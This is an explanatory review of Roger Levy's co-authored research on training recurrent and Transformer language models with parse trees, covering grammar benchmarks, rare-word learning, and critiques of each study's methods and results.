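# Roger Levy's later work on structural guidance for language models

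## What is structural supervision, and what had the 2019 study shown?

Structural supervision means training a language model on the parse trees of sentences, which group words into phrases, as well as on the words themselves. An ordinary language model gets only text, so it has to learn grammar from which words tend to follow which. Researchers want to know whether the trees help a model learn grammar, and in particular whether they let it learn from less text.

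Roger Levy, a psycholinguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has co-authored several experiments on this question. According to his profile on the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences website, he studies how people process and acquire language, and he founded the world's first Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory in San Diego before moving to MIT in 2016. He also helped develop surprisal theory, which ties how hard a word is to process to how predictable it is in context.

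The line of work starts with *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019). Levy co-authored this paper and two follow-ups, but was not the first author of any of them. Ethan Wilcox, Peng Qian, Richard Futrell, Ryosuke Kohita, Levy and Miguel Ballesteros studied rare words in *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). Qian, Tahira Naseem, Levy and Ramón Fernandez Astudillo added trees to Transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and its successors, in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021).

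### Language models and surprisal

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. It usually works from left to right: given the words so far, it puts a probability on every possible next word, and the product of these is the probability of the whole string. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

S(wᵢ) = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The unit of surprisal is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits.

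Psycholinguists care about this quantity because it tracks reading time. In a 2022 talk in Paris, *The Acquisition and Processing of Grammatical Structure*, Levy presented data in which people slow down by roughly 10 milliseconds for each tenfold drop in a word's probability, across six orders of magnitude.

### From a tree to a sequence of steps

A constituency parse is a tree that groups the words of a sentence into nested, labelled phrases. In "The birds sing", the sentence (S) contains a noun phrase (NP), "The birds", and a verb phrase (VP), "sing". Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016) generated such trees in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* using three kinds of step. NT(X) opens a phrase with the label X, a word step produces a word, and REDUCE closes the innermost open phrase.

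| Step | Action | Built so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NT(S) | (S |
| 2 | NT(NP) | (S (NP |
| 3 | The | (S (NP The |
| 4 | birds | (S (NP The birds |
| 5 | REDUCE | (S (NP The birds) |
| 6 | NT(VP) | (S (NP The birds) (VP |
| 7 | sing | (S (NP The birds) (VP sing |
| 8 | REDUCE | (S (NP The birds) (VP sing) |
| 9 | REDUCE | (S (NP The birds) (VP sing)) |

That makes nine steps for three words. Each tree has exactly one such action sequence, so the joint probability of the words and the tree is a product over the steps a₁ to a_R (here R is 9):

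p(words, tree) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(a_R | a₁ … a_R₋₁)

This is the ordinary language-model formula with steps in place of words, so any network that can predict the next word can also learn to predict the next step.

### Getting back to the words

The trouble comes at test time. A grammar test needs the probability of the words alone, and the model supplies the probability of the words together with one particular tree. Many trees may fit the same words. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, used sentences that begin like "When the dog scratched the vet". At that point "the vet" may be the thing the dog scratched, or it may be the subject of a new clause ("the vet took off the muzzle"). The probability of the words has to include both readings and every other possible one:

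p(words) = Σ p(words, tree), summed over all trees that fit the words

This summing is called marginalisation. The number of trees grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. Simpler probabilistic grammars can still compute the sum efficiently because they treat the choices inside a phrase as independent of what lies outside it, so many trees can share the same partial results. In these neural models, every step depends on all the earlier steps, so partial results cannot be shared in this way and the exact sum is intractable.

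The usual remedy is beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising partial sequences and drops the rest. Stern, Fried and Klein (2017), in *Effective Inference for Generative Neural Parsing*, found that the standard version fails badly with this kind of model. It ranks partial sequences with the same number of steps against each other. In their parser, producing a word means choosing among 6,870 words, while opening a phrase means choosing among only 26 types, so opening another phrase nearly always looks better than producing the next word. Even with 1,000 candidates, the search scored only 52.97 out of 100 for recovering the correct trees.

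Their solution, word-synchronous beam search, compares candidate parses only once they have reached the same word. For example, it compares a parse that has just produced "birds" with others that have just produced the same word, however many phrases each has opened on the way. The best score rose to 92.93, and a further refinement raised it slightly.

For the 2019 study, Wilcox and colleagues set the beam at 100 partial parses during the search and 10 at each word. They added up the probabilities of the remaining parses to approximate the probability of the sentence so far, and calculated each word's surprisal from the drop between one total and the next. Each total is a lower bound, because including the missing parses could only increase it. But surprisal depends on the ratio of two such bounds, so the estimate may be too high or too low. The team spot-checked the beams by hand and found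 the correct parse almost always at the top, which is reassuring but doesn't measure the remaining error.

### Three models and two comparisons

The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads words in order and carries forward a summary of the past. It receives no trees in these studies. The ActionLSTM is an LSTM trained on action sequences, so it learns to predict phrase boundaries along with words, but it processes REDUCE, the action that completes a phrase, like any other symbol. The Recurrent Neural Network Grammar (RNNG) learns from the same trees and also performs composition: at each REDUCE, it takes the parts of the finished phrase off a stack, runs an LSTM over them in both directions, and puts back a single vector representing the whole phrase.

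The difference matters for words that are far apart in the string but close together in the tree. *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search* (Hale, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "the hungry cat", which takes up five symbols without composition (three words and two brackets) and one with it. Composition also reduces a long subject to one symbol, so the verb comes right after it.

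Comparing the LSTM with the ActionLSTM therefore tests tree supervision, and comparing the ActionLSTM with the RNNG tests composition. The second comparison does not perfectly isolate composition, because when the team built the ActionLSTM, it also removed the RNNG's stack and its separate record of the words produced.

### What the tests measure

The standard example compares "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The keys to the cabinet is", and a model passes if it gives "are" the higher probability. The verb has to agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is nearer, so a model that matches the verb to the most recent noun will give "is" the higher probability. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, showed why tests need such sentences. In Wikipedia text, a network that saw only the nouns before the verb could still get about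 95% of agreement cases right, so high average accuracy on natural text is poor evidence that a model has learned grammar. On the harder cases, their LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance.

The sentences also have to come in closely matched pairs, because probability depends on meaning as well as grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), which Levy co-wrote, reports that GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Within matched pairs, the models tested gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the team pooled the sentences and looked for a cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical ones, separation never exceeded 0.75 on a scale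 where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. A good score on these tests therefore means that a model ranks two similar sentences correctly, not that it can sort grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general.

The papers often call a model's behaviour "human-like" when it matches linguists' judgments of which English sentences are grammatical. The teams tested no human participants in the 2019 study or in either follow-up.

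Two studies give some reason to accept the stand-in. Hu and colleagues found that the difference in the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in a pair correlates with the difference in how acceptable people rate them, in English and Chinese. Hale and colleagues recorded brain activity from 33 people listening to a chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and an RNNG's surprisal predicted part of the signal that an LSTM's did not.

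But it is much easier for a model to match people on which sentence is worse than on how much worse it is. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) provided direct evidence on this, using word-by-word reading times from thirty people per item. From this kind of data, Levy concluded in his 2022 talk that standard models do not match people quantitatively when a sentence breaks a grammatical expectation. He called the models a useful scientific tool, but not a theory of how people process language.

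### The 2019 results

Wilcox and colleagues trained all three models on the same set of about 950,000 words of newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-annotated trees. They kept the phrase boundaries and main labels but removed the marks that link a word like "what" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. Without those marks, the trees did not contain the answers to the filler–gap tests described below.

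One set of tests concerned "ever", which needs a negative word in the right structural position. "No senator that supported the measure has ever found any support" is grammatical. "The senator that supported no measure has ever found any support" is ungrammatical, even though "no" still comes before "ever". The RNNG preferred the correct version in 85% of items and the ActionLSTM in 88%, both significantly better than the LSTM. With only 27 items, this gap is about one item, so composition made no visible difference. However, a misplaced "no" still made "ever" less surprising than no negation at all, and no model did significantly better than chance when "any" replaced "ever".

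The larger set of tests concerned filler–gap dependencies. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the filler is "what" and the gap is the empty object position after "devoured". The team compared four versions of each sentence, with "what" or "that", and with or without an object. A model that has learned the dependency should find an object surprising after "what" ("I know what the lion devoured the gazelle") and a missing object surprising after "that". The score combines the two penalties. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts one from the other, which would cancel them out; this looks like a slip in the signs.)

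The RNNG significantly outperformed the LSTM in 8 of the 13 cases where a competent model should have shown a strong effect, and the ActionLSTM outperformed the LSTM in 5. The RNNG also outperformed the ActionLSTM in 6, so composition seems to have provided a benefit beyond that of the trees themselves.

The best evidence for this comes from sentences with extra words between filler and gap. The RNNG's effect stayed above 1.3 standard deviations even with modifiers of 8 to 12 words. The ActionLSTM's effect was 1.02 without a modifier and fell below 0.4 with a modifier of any length. With a short modifier, the plain LSTM showed a stronger effect than the ActionLSTM, at 0.98. Training on trees without composition helped very little with this skill.

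The main failure was with embedded clauses. In English, several of these can separate a filler from its gap, as in "I know who the chauffeur said your aunt insulted at the party". Both supervised models showed a strong effect with no embedding but no significant effect after one added layer. The LSTM's effect started small and also faded. Two LSTMs trained on far more text maintained the dependency longer, but one did better than the other. For gaps in object position, a Google model trained on about 800 million words maintained the effect through three layers, while the effect in a model trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia weakened significantly after one.

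This failure also affects the study's tests of "islands", phrases that cannot contain a gap linked to a filler outside them. A model passes an island test by showing no dependency between the two. A model that loses track of the filler in any embedded clause will also pass, even if it has not learned the island constraint, so the team called its island results inconclusive.

Futrell and colleagues found a similar trade-off between trees and text in a companion study. An opening like "As the doctor studied the textbook" must be followed by a main clause. An RNNG trained on about a million words assigned lower probability to sentences that ended without one, as did the Wikipedia LSTM, but an LSTM trained on the RNNG's small corpus did not. Only the two large LSTMs used the fact that "struggled", unlike "scratched", cannot take an object. One contrast alone would not support a general conclusion,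 but the pattern suggests that trees can replace a good deal of text for learning sentence structure, and less for learning how a particular word is used.

Most words in any corpus are rare, but no one had shown whether syntactic trees help a model learn nouns and verbs that appear only two or three times in its training data. It was also unknown whether what a model learns about a word in one construction, such as active sentences, carries over to another, such as passive ones. All the supervised models were recurrent networks, and the results might not extend to Transformers, which have no built-in stack or running summary of the past. The million-word training set was also small. Large LSTMs had already outperformed the supervised models on embedded clauses, so it was unclear how much of the advantage would remain with more data.

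## Do parse trees help a model learn the grammar of rare words?

Wilcox and colleagues found in their 2020 follow-up that parse trees mostly do help a model learn the grammar of rare words. Both models trained on trees did significantly better than the LSTM in 10 of the 13 tests. The three exceptions all tested words in constructions where those words had never appeared during training, and these results complicate the team's explanation of why trees help.

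According to Zipf's law, a few words in a corpus occur very often and most occur only a handful of times. A model that needed hundreds of examples to learn that a noun is plural could not learn the grammar of most nouns.

Small models still do poorly on rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sentences built around words whose frequency in the training text is known. Across eight model designs trained on 10 million words, average accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on the least frequent words than on the most frequent. With 100 million words, the gap was 16 points. None of these models were trained on parse trees.

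### How the study worked

To test learning from a few examples, a researcher has to know how often each word occurred in training, and in what role. The team therefore used the Penn Treebank again, one of the largest corpora in which experts have marked both trees and parts of speech by hand. An automatic parser could have labeled far more text, but its mistakes would matter a great deal for a word that occurs only twice.

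The team compared the LSTM, ActionLSTM and RNNG with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. This baseline shows how well a model can do by memorizing short strings of words.

Target words fell into eight "exposure buckets" by how often they occurred in training: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6–10, 11–20, 21–30 and 50–100 times. The standard design used 40 words per bucket, half from each grammatical category, and 20 sentences per word. Each sentence had a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, for a total of 40 × 8 × 20 × 2 = 12,800 sentences per test. All the other words in the sentences occurred at least 50 times in training, so only the target could be rare.

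The tests cover whether a noun is singular or plural and whether a verb is transitive (takes a direct object) or intransitive. They measure whether a model can learn these features from a few examples, and whether it can apply them in a construction where the word never occurred in training, which is called syntactic invariance. For nouns, the new construction is the polar (yes/no) question, which puts the verb first, and for verbs it is the passive.

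| Feature | Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun number | Statement | The president is | The president are |
| Noun number | Polar question | Is the president | Are the president |
| Transitivity | Active | The doctor can cure the patient today. | The doctor can cure today. |
| Transitivity | Passive | The doctor was cured yesterday. | The doctor cured yesterday. |

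For the transfer tests, the team removed the 15 nouns that occurred in both statements and polar questions. They also chose verbs that had occurred in the past tense but never as a past participle, the form the passive needs. Three other passive tests used verbs that did occur in the passive, to check that the models had learned the construction at all.

The next table shows in how many of the eight buckets each model chose the grammatical version significantly more often than chance. The last column comes from a regression comparing each supervised model's accuracy with the LSTM's across all buckets.

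| Test | 5-gram | LSTM | ActionLSTM | RNNG | Significantly better than the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Number, prepositional phrase | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | Both |
| Number, relative clause | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Both |
| Active, infinitive | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Both |
| Active, past tense | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Passive | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Passive, short modifier | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Both |
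| Passive, long modifier | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | Both |
| **Transfer:** polar question | 0 | 8 | 5 | 7 | Neither (ActionLSTM worse) |
| **Transfer:** polar question, modifier | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 | RNNG only |
| **Transfer:** passive | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | Both |
| **Transfer:** passive, short modifier | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ActionLSTM only |
| **Transfer:** passive, long modifier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Both |

### Rare words in familiar constructions

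In simple statements like "The president is", all three neural models beat chance in every bucket, even for nouns that occur only twice. The models differed when other words separated the noun from its verb, as in "The petitions near the old investment are". The LSTM beat chance on these sentences in one bucket, the RNNG in four and the ActionLSTM in seven. The 5-gram could do no better than chance, because "petitions" lies outside its four-word window. The ActionLSTM's seven buckets must include at least three of the four rarest, so it beat chance on nouns that occur five times or fewer.

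The regression measures the average advantage of trees over all buckets, from 2 occurrences to 100, so it doesn't show that trees help most with rare words. In the prepositional-phrase test, accuracy rose significantly with the number of occurrences for both supervised models but not for the LSTM, so the advantage of trees seems to have grown as nouns became more common. Trees apparently help a model learn more from each additional example.

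Transitivity is harder to learn because the only evidence that a verb cannot take an object is that it appears without one, and two occurrences are not much evidence. The supervised models still beat chance in almost every bucket of the active tests, while the LSTM did so in 6 buckets with infinitives and 5 with the past tense.

Oddly, the LSTM's accuracy in the past-tense test fell as verbs became more common, probably because "-ed" forms are ambiguous. "Cured" can be a past tense, which needs an object ("cured the patient"), or part of a passive, which has none ("was cured"). The more common an "-ed" form was in the training text, the more often it occurred in the passive (a correlation of 0.39). An LSTM that does not distinguish the two uses will learn that "cured" often has no object after it and will give "The doctor cured today" too high a probability.

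The team checked this explanation. When a larger share of a verb's uses were passive, the LSTM was less accurate and the supervised models were more accurate. Wilcox and colleagues note that the supervised models also predict parts of speech. Infinitives like "can cure" are not ambiguous in this way, and the LSTM's accuracy on them did not decline as the share of passive uses rose.

### Singular and transitive by default

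When the models have seen only a few examples of a word, they tend to treat nouns as singular and verbs as transitive. With more examples, they improve mostly on plural nouns and intransitive verbs.

The team took this as support for a hypothesis from *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) that singular is an LSTM's default and plural needs specific evidence. Jumelet and colleagues had split an LSTM's predictions into the parts that come from each word and a part that comes from fixed terms in the network. They found that predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but predictions of singular verbs did not.

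Each bucket in the standard design contains equal numbers from both categories, so a model that always chose the singular would get exactly half the items right. A default therefore cannot push a score above chance by itself, but it does affect what a middling score means. A model with 60% accuracy could be right on 95% of singular nouns and only 25% of plural ones.

Parse trees helped the models overcome their bias toward treating nouns as singular. With enough examples, both supervised models, the ActionLSTM and the RNNG, also got plural nouns right in statements, whereas the LSTM's singular bias was as strong for nouns that occurred 100 times as for those that occurred twice. For verbs in active sentences, however, the supervised models had a strong transitive bias, while the LSTM had no obvious bias.

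In polar questions, the models did better on plural nouns, if anything. Wilcox and colleagues consider this consistent with a singular default, since "is" would then be a weaker cue to a singular noun than "are" is to a plural one. That is plausible, but if a singular default can explain better scores on singulars in one test and on plurals in another, either result gives it only limited support.

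The transitive default seen in recurrent networks also appears in BERT, a Transformer that predicts missing words. In *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020) taught BERT invented verbs using one or two sentences for each. After a sentence like "The boy will [verb] himself", BERT extended the verb to the version without an object in only about 25% of runs, compared with about 75% in the other direction.

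Another experiment helps separate knowledge of a rule from knowledge of a word. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. On natural sentences, its error rate for agreement was 3.3% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 8.8% when they had not, so what it had learned mostly carried over to new pairs. But on nonsense sentences, its error rate was 62.5% when the wrong verb form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. Further tests suggested that BERT had often failed to learn whether a rare form was singular or plural, rather than failing to apply the agreement rule. The errors on rare plural nouns in the 2020 study may have a similar cause.

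### Transfer to a new construction

The supervised models did not outperform the LSTM on every construction tested, contrary to what Wilcox and colleagues write in their introduction. On simple polar questions, the RNNG was no better than the LSTM, and the ActionLSTM was significantly worse. With a modifier added ("Are the very big and important hearings"), the RNNG did significantly better than the LSTM, but the ActionLSTM did not.

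The successes are also modest. No model passed 70% accuracy on polar questions, so the LSTM's success in all eight buckets means only that it was reliably above chance. The team suggests that the training text had too few polar questions, since statements outnumber them by about 1,000 to 1.

The 5-gram's results on the passive show why verbs with passive uses in training had to be excluded. With those verbs included, it beat chance in all eight buckets of the simplest test, because it could rely on stored strings like "was cured". Without them, it beat chance in only one bucket, while the neural models still did so in five or six, so they had learned something from a verb's active uses that carried over to the passive.

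But only 56 verbs met the requirement, an average of seven per bucket instead of 40, and none of the most frequent ones were transitive. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence, because the regression allows for differences between sentences but not between verbs. It may therefore count 20 sentences about one verb as 20 separate pieces of evidence. One or two unusual verbs could noticeably change the result for a bucket.

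It is also unclear what carried over. A rare verb in a newspaper has meaningful words around it, so a model could associate it with a familiar verb of similar meaning and copy that verb's passive uses without learning a general rule that connects active and passive sentences.

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tried to separate these possibilities. People and language models learned the invented verb "blorked" from active sentences only, and then had to place its subjects and objects correctly in passive ones. In one experiment the subjects were white things and the objects red things, a combination that fits no known English verb. People were about as accurate on passives as on actives, but every language model was less accurate on passives. Some of the models succeeded when the subjects were people and the objects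 were drinks, a combination that fits the verb "sip".

Wilson and Frank conclude that these models extend a verb to the passive by analogy with verbs of similar meaning. The models were small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and were not trained on parse trees, so the experiment does not settle whether trees would help. It does make the 2020 transfer scores weaker evidence that a model has learned an abstract rule.

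### Does composition explain the RNNG's advantage?

Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the RNNG transfers better because it uses the tree to organise its computation, not merely because it trains on trees. The ActionLSTM trains on the same trees but lacks composition, so on this account composition explains the RNNG's advantage.

The bucket counts offer some support. Over the five transfer tests combined, the RNNG was above chance in 30 of 40 buckets, the LSTM in 25 and the ActionLSTM in 21.

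An earlier experiment on the same treebank supports the same conclusion. In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) removed parts of an RNNG and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The full RNNG scored 105.2, and removing its separate record of the words produced raised this only to 106.1. Removing the stack, where composition happens, raised it to 113.1, hardly better than an ordinary LSTM at 113.4. The ActionLSTM lacks both parts, and these figures suggest that the missing word record is not its main weakness.

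Still, the 2020 data do not fully support this inference. The team tested the RNNG and the ActionLSTM each against the LSTM but reported no test of the two against each other. On polar questions, the LSTM, which had neither trees nor composition, did about as well as the RNNG, so composition may only have made up for something that the ActionLSTM lost by learning trees. In the passive test with a short modifier, the result depends on the measure: the RNNG was above chance in more buckets, but only the ActionLSTM was significantly better than the LSTM.

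The results for nouns in statements fit the team's explanation less well. The ActionLSTM outscored the RNNG when a long phrase separated the noun from its verb, which is where composition should help most. It led by 7 buckets to 4 with a prepositional phrase and 7 to 5 with a relative clause. Perhaps the RNNG's single vector for the subject does not reliably preserve whether a rare noun is singular or plural, but the study did not test this.

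Composition is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for the passive results but a much less convincing one for the other results. Differences in model size could also have contributed, so *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) later compared these designs at closely matched sizes.

### One small corpus and no Transformer

All the training data came from about a million words of English newspaper text, and how hard a rare word is to learn depends on the rest of the corpus. Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words did better on rare words than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had occurred equally often. A model probably learns more from a larger corpus about the contexts in which a rare word appears. An LSTM trained on more text might therefore match the supervised models without any parse trees.

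Frequency may also matter less once a word is moderately common. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested three pretrained Transformers on agreement and on reflexive pronouns such as "themselves". A noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance. This does not conflict with the result of Levy's 2020 study, which stopped at 100 occurrences, because Yu, Sie and colleagues compared nouns that occurred between roughly 100 and a million times.

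Modern models also tend to split words into pieces, so a plural "-s" can be familiar even when the noun is not. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the problem, but point out that many of the pieces are also rare.

The study did not include any Transformers. In 2021, Qian and colleagues did not yet know whether Transformers could benefit from structural supervision as recurrent networks had.

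## How were parse trees added to a Transformer, and did they help?

Qian and colleagues reported in 2021 that parse trees helped a Transformer learn grammar, but how much they helped depended on how the model used them. The gains were clearest when the model generated the tree together with the words. When trained on the larger of two corpora, such models closed 36% to 58% of the gap to the pretrained GPT-2, which had learned from more than 170 times as much text.

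A Transformer is a different case from the recurrent networks of the earlier studies, in which recent words tend to crowd out older ones. It keeps a separate vector for every earlier position and looks back at all of them through attention. In the standard formula, which Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, also use, the weight that position i gives to position j is

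weight(i → j) ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q and k are vectors that the network computes for each position, and d is the number of entries in each. The network uses the weights to average the information from the positions it can see. Each layer runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel.

When a Transformer predicts the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are", it can attend directly to "keys", so it has less need to compress the subject into one vector. The benefit of adding trees was therefore not obvious. But nothing in the architecture favours "keys" over "cabinet". The model has to learn from text which earlier words matter, and a tree supplies much of that information directly.

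An earlier study that Levy co-authored had given some reason to add parse trees to a Transformer. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 1 to 42 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of news text. Over this range, the type of model affected grammar scores more than the amount of text did. The RNNG matched the scores of a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as much text. Transformers also scored well once they had 14 million tokens.

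### Three ways to add a tree

The simplest design is the PLM ("parsing as language model"). The team trained an ordinary Transformer on action sequences instead of plain sentences and added symbols to its vocabulary for opening and closing phrases. This makes the PLM the Transformer counterpart of the ActionLSTM. It can attend to the phrase boundaries it has already produced, but it does not perform composition.

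PLM-mask trains on the same sequences and also restricts attention. In each layer, one head attends only to the last phrase that is still open, another attends only to what lies outside that phrase, and the remaining heads are unrestricted. The model sets the forbidden weights to zero and updates the restriction as the tree grows. After "(S (NP The birds", for example, the noun phrase is still open, so the first head attends to "The birds" and the second to the part of the tree outside it. Once the noun phrase has closed and a verb phrase has opened, the first head attends only to the new verb phrase, and the second attends to the finished subject.

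The masks give the Transformer a local view that its architecture lacks. They do not add composition, since "The birds" remains two words after its phrase closes. *Transformer Grammars* (2022), which describes the 2021 model as perhaps its closest relative, added composition.

The scaffold model, ScLM, reads plain sentences and predicts the next word, like any language model, but during training it has a second output that predicts parsing steps. One version, ScLM-next, predicts the steps that come just after each word. For "birds" these are REDUCE and NT(VP), which close the noun phrase and open the verb phrase. The other version, ScLM-past, predicts the steps just before each word, so it predicts the same pair for "sing". The second output chooses each group of steps as a single item from a fixed list of 3,756, which the team collected from the parsed training and development text. The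 team hopes that learning to predict the steps will help the network build better internal representations of the sentence. At test time the team drops the second output and uses the model as an ordinary language model.

The designs therefore differ a good deal in how much computation they need. ScLM needs extra computation only in training. Both PLMs process longer sequences, and because each step attends to all the earlier ones, a sequence three times as long requires about nine times as many comparisons. At test time, the PLMs also need Stern and colleagues' word-synchronous beam search, which the team ran with the same beam sizes as in the 2019 study.

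### The training text and its trees

All the Transformers had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters in its standard form. The team trained them from scratch on text from BLLIP, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1987 to 1989, using a smaller corpus of 14 million tokens and a larger one of 46 million. (Qian and colleagues' results section gives 42 million for the larger corpus, as does the 2020 study.) At each size, they trained the plain model, the PLM and PLM-mask three times each from different random starting points, and each version of the scaffold four times. These repeated runs can show whether a result is a fluke of one run, but there are too few of them to settle differences of two or three percentage points.

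No one had marked trees by hand for all this text, so the team used Kitaev and Klein's automatic parser. On the test portion of the Penn Treebank, it scored 93.55 out of 100 for agreement with the hand-made trees, or 95.13 with word representations pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The treebank sentences and the 2021 study's text both come from the *Wall Street Journal*, which worked in the study's favour. The parser would probably make more mistakes on other kinds of writing.

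The parser learned its grammar from the hand-annotated treebank, which matters for the study's central claim that trees can partly replace very large amounts of text. The language model sees less text, but the method also relies on years of skilled human work and, in its better-scoring version, on a parser that uses a large body of outside text. This kind of parser isn't available for a language with no treebank.

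### What the two benchmarks ask

The first benchmark is the SG Test Suites, which Hu and colleagues assembled for their 2020 study. It has 34 suites of English sentences, usually with 20 to 30 items each, and covers phenomena such as agreement, filler–gap dependencies and garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong analysis. Most items come in four versions, and the model has to get several comparisons between them right. One garden-path item looks like this:

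| | Without "who was" | With "who was" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous verb** | The child kicked in the chaos found … | The child who was kicked in the chaos found … |
| **Unambiguous verb** | The child forgotten in the chaos found … | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found … |

After "The child kicked in the chaos", the word "found" is surprising because a reader will probably have taken "kicked" as the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", or adding "who was" before it, rules out that reading. To pass the item, a model must assign "found" a lower surprisal, meaning a higher probability, after each of these changes. Adding "who was" must also lower the surprisal more with "kicked" than with "forgotten", because only "kicked" was ambiguous. Random guessing would pass about 25% of items across the suites.

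The second benchmark, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. Individual English speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time.

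Beam search was too slow to run on all 67,000 BLiMP pairs, so Qian and colleagues used the first 100 from each set and called this subset BLiMP-10%. Guessing would score 0.25 on the SG suites and 0.5 on BLiMP, so an accuracy of 0.75 is further above chance on the SG suites.

### How much of the gap did trees close?

The table gives average accuracy for models trained on the larger corpus, with the pretrained GPT-2 small for comparison. The share of the gap closed is the tree model's gain over the plain model divided by the pretrained model's lead over the plain model. For the PLM on the SG suites, that is (0.723 − 0.665) / (0.808 − 0.665), or 41%.

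| Model | SG accuracy | Share of SG gap closed | BLiMP-10% accuracy | Share of BLiMP-10% gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 0.665 | – | 0.708 | – |
| PLM | 0.723 | 41% | 0.751 | 36% |
| PLM-mask | 0.748 | 58% | 0.753 | 38% |
| Pretrained GPT-2 small | 0.808 | – | 0.827 | – |

Qian and colleagues write that the PLM method closes the gap on the SG suites "by about half" and describe the gain on BLiMP as more modest. "About half" is fair as an average of the two designs but high for the PLM alone. In a typical SG suite, the PLM passes one or two more items than the plain model.

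The pretrained GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages, which Warstadt and colleagues estimate at about 8 billion tokens. They also found that, for models trained on up to 83 million tokens, BLiMP accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text doubled. If that pattern continued to 8 billion tokens, closing 36% to 38% of the gap would match the gain from training on about six or seven times as much text. This estimate is rough because it extends the trend far beyond the data behind it and treats web pages and newspaper articles as interchangeable.

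The smaller gain on BLiMP also makes sense because several of its sets test facts about particular words, for example that "broke" and not "broken" is the past tense, or that "boast" does not normally take a person as its object. Labelled phrases provide little information about such facts, as the 2019 experiments with recurrent networks had suggested.

A more serious problem is that the plain Transformer in the 2021 study was probably a weaker baseline than it needed to be. Hu and colleagues had also trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on BLLIP, and it scored roughly as well on their suites as the pretrained GPT-2. In the 2021 study, a plain model with the same kind of architecture, vocabulary and training text fell 14 points short. The two teams may have trained their models differently, and Transformers can be sensitive to such choices on small corpora. A stronger baseline would leave a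 smaller gap to close, and adding trees might then help less. The comparison between models within the 2021 study is safer than the comparison with GPT-2, though training settings that hurt the plain model could also have affected the others unequally.

The vocabulary carries information from outside the training corpus. All the Transformers split words into pieces that OpenAI had derived from GPT-2's much larger training text. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on whole words, its grammar scores dropped sharply. The 2021 models all share this advantage, so it does not explain the differences between them, but it means none of them learned from 46 million tokens alone. It also makes the comparison with the RNNG unfair, because Qian and colleagues copied the RNNG's scores from the 2020 study, where it used whole words. The RNNG scored well below every Transformer, a result that later work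 re-examined.

### Better grammar without better prediction

Models trained on the same corpus reached very similar perplexities, but their grammar scores differed widely. Trees therefore do not seem to help by making models better at predicting newspaper text in general. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that, on their largest corpus, the RNNG predicted text worse than the LSTM, with a perplexity of 69.6 against 57.1, although RNNGs did better on the grammar tests overall.

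The perplexity figures for the PLMs are only approximate. The team computed each test sentence's probability using its gold (reference) tree, rather than summing over possible trees as it did for the grammar tests. The tree models and the plain model were therefore not doing quite the same task, so small differences in perplexity between them mean little.

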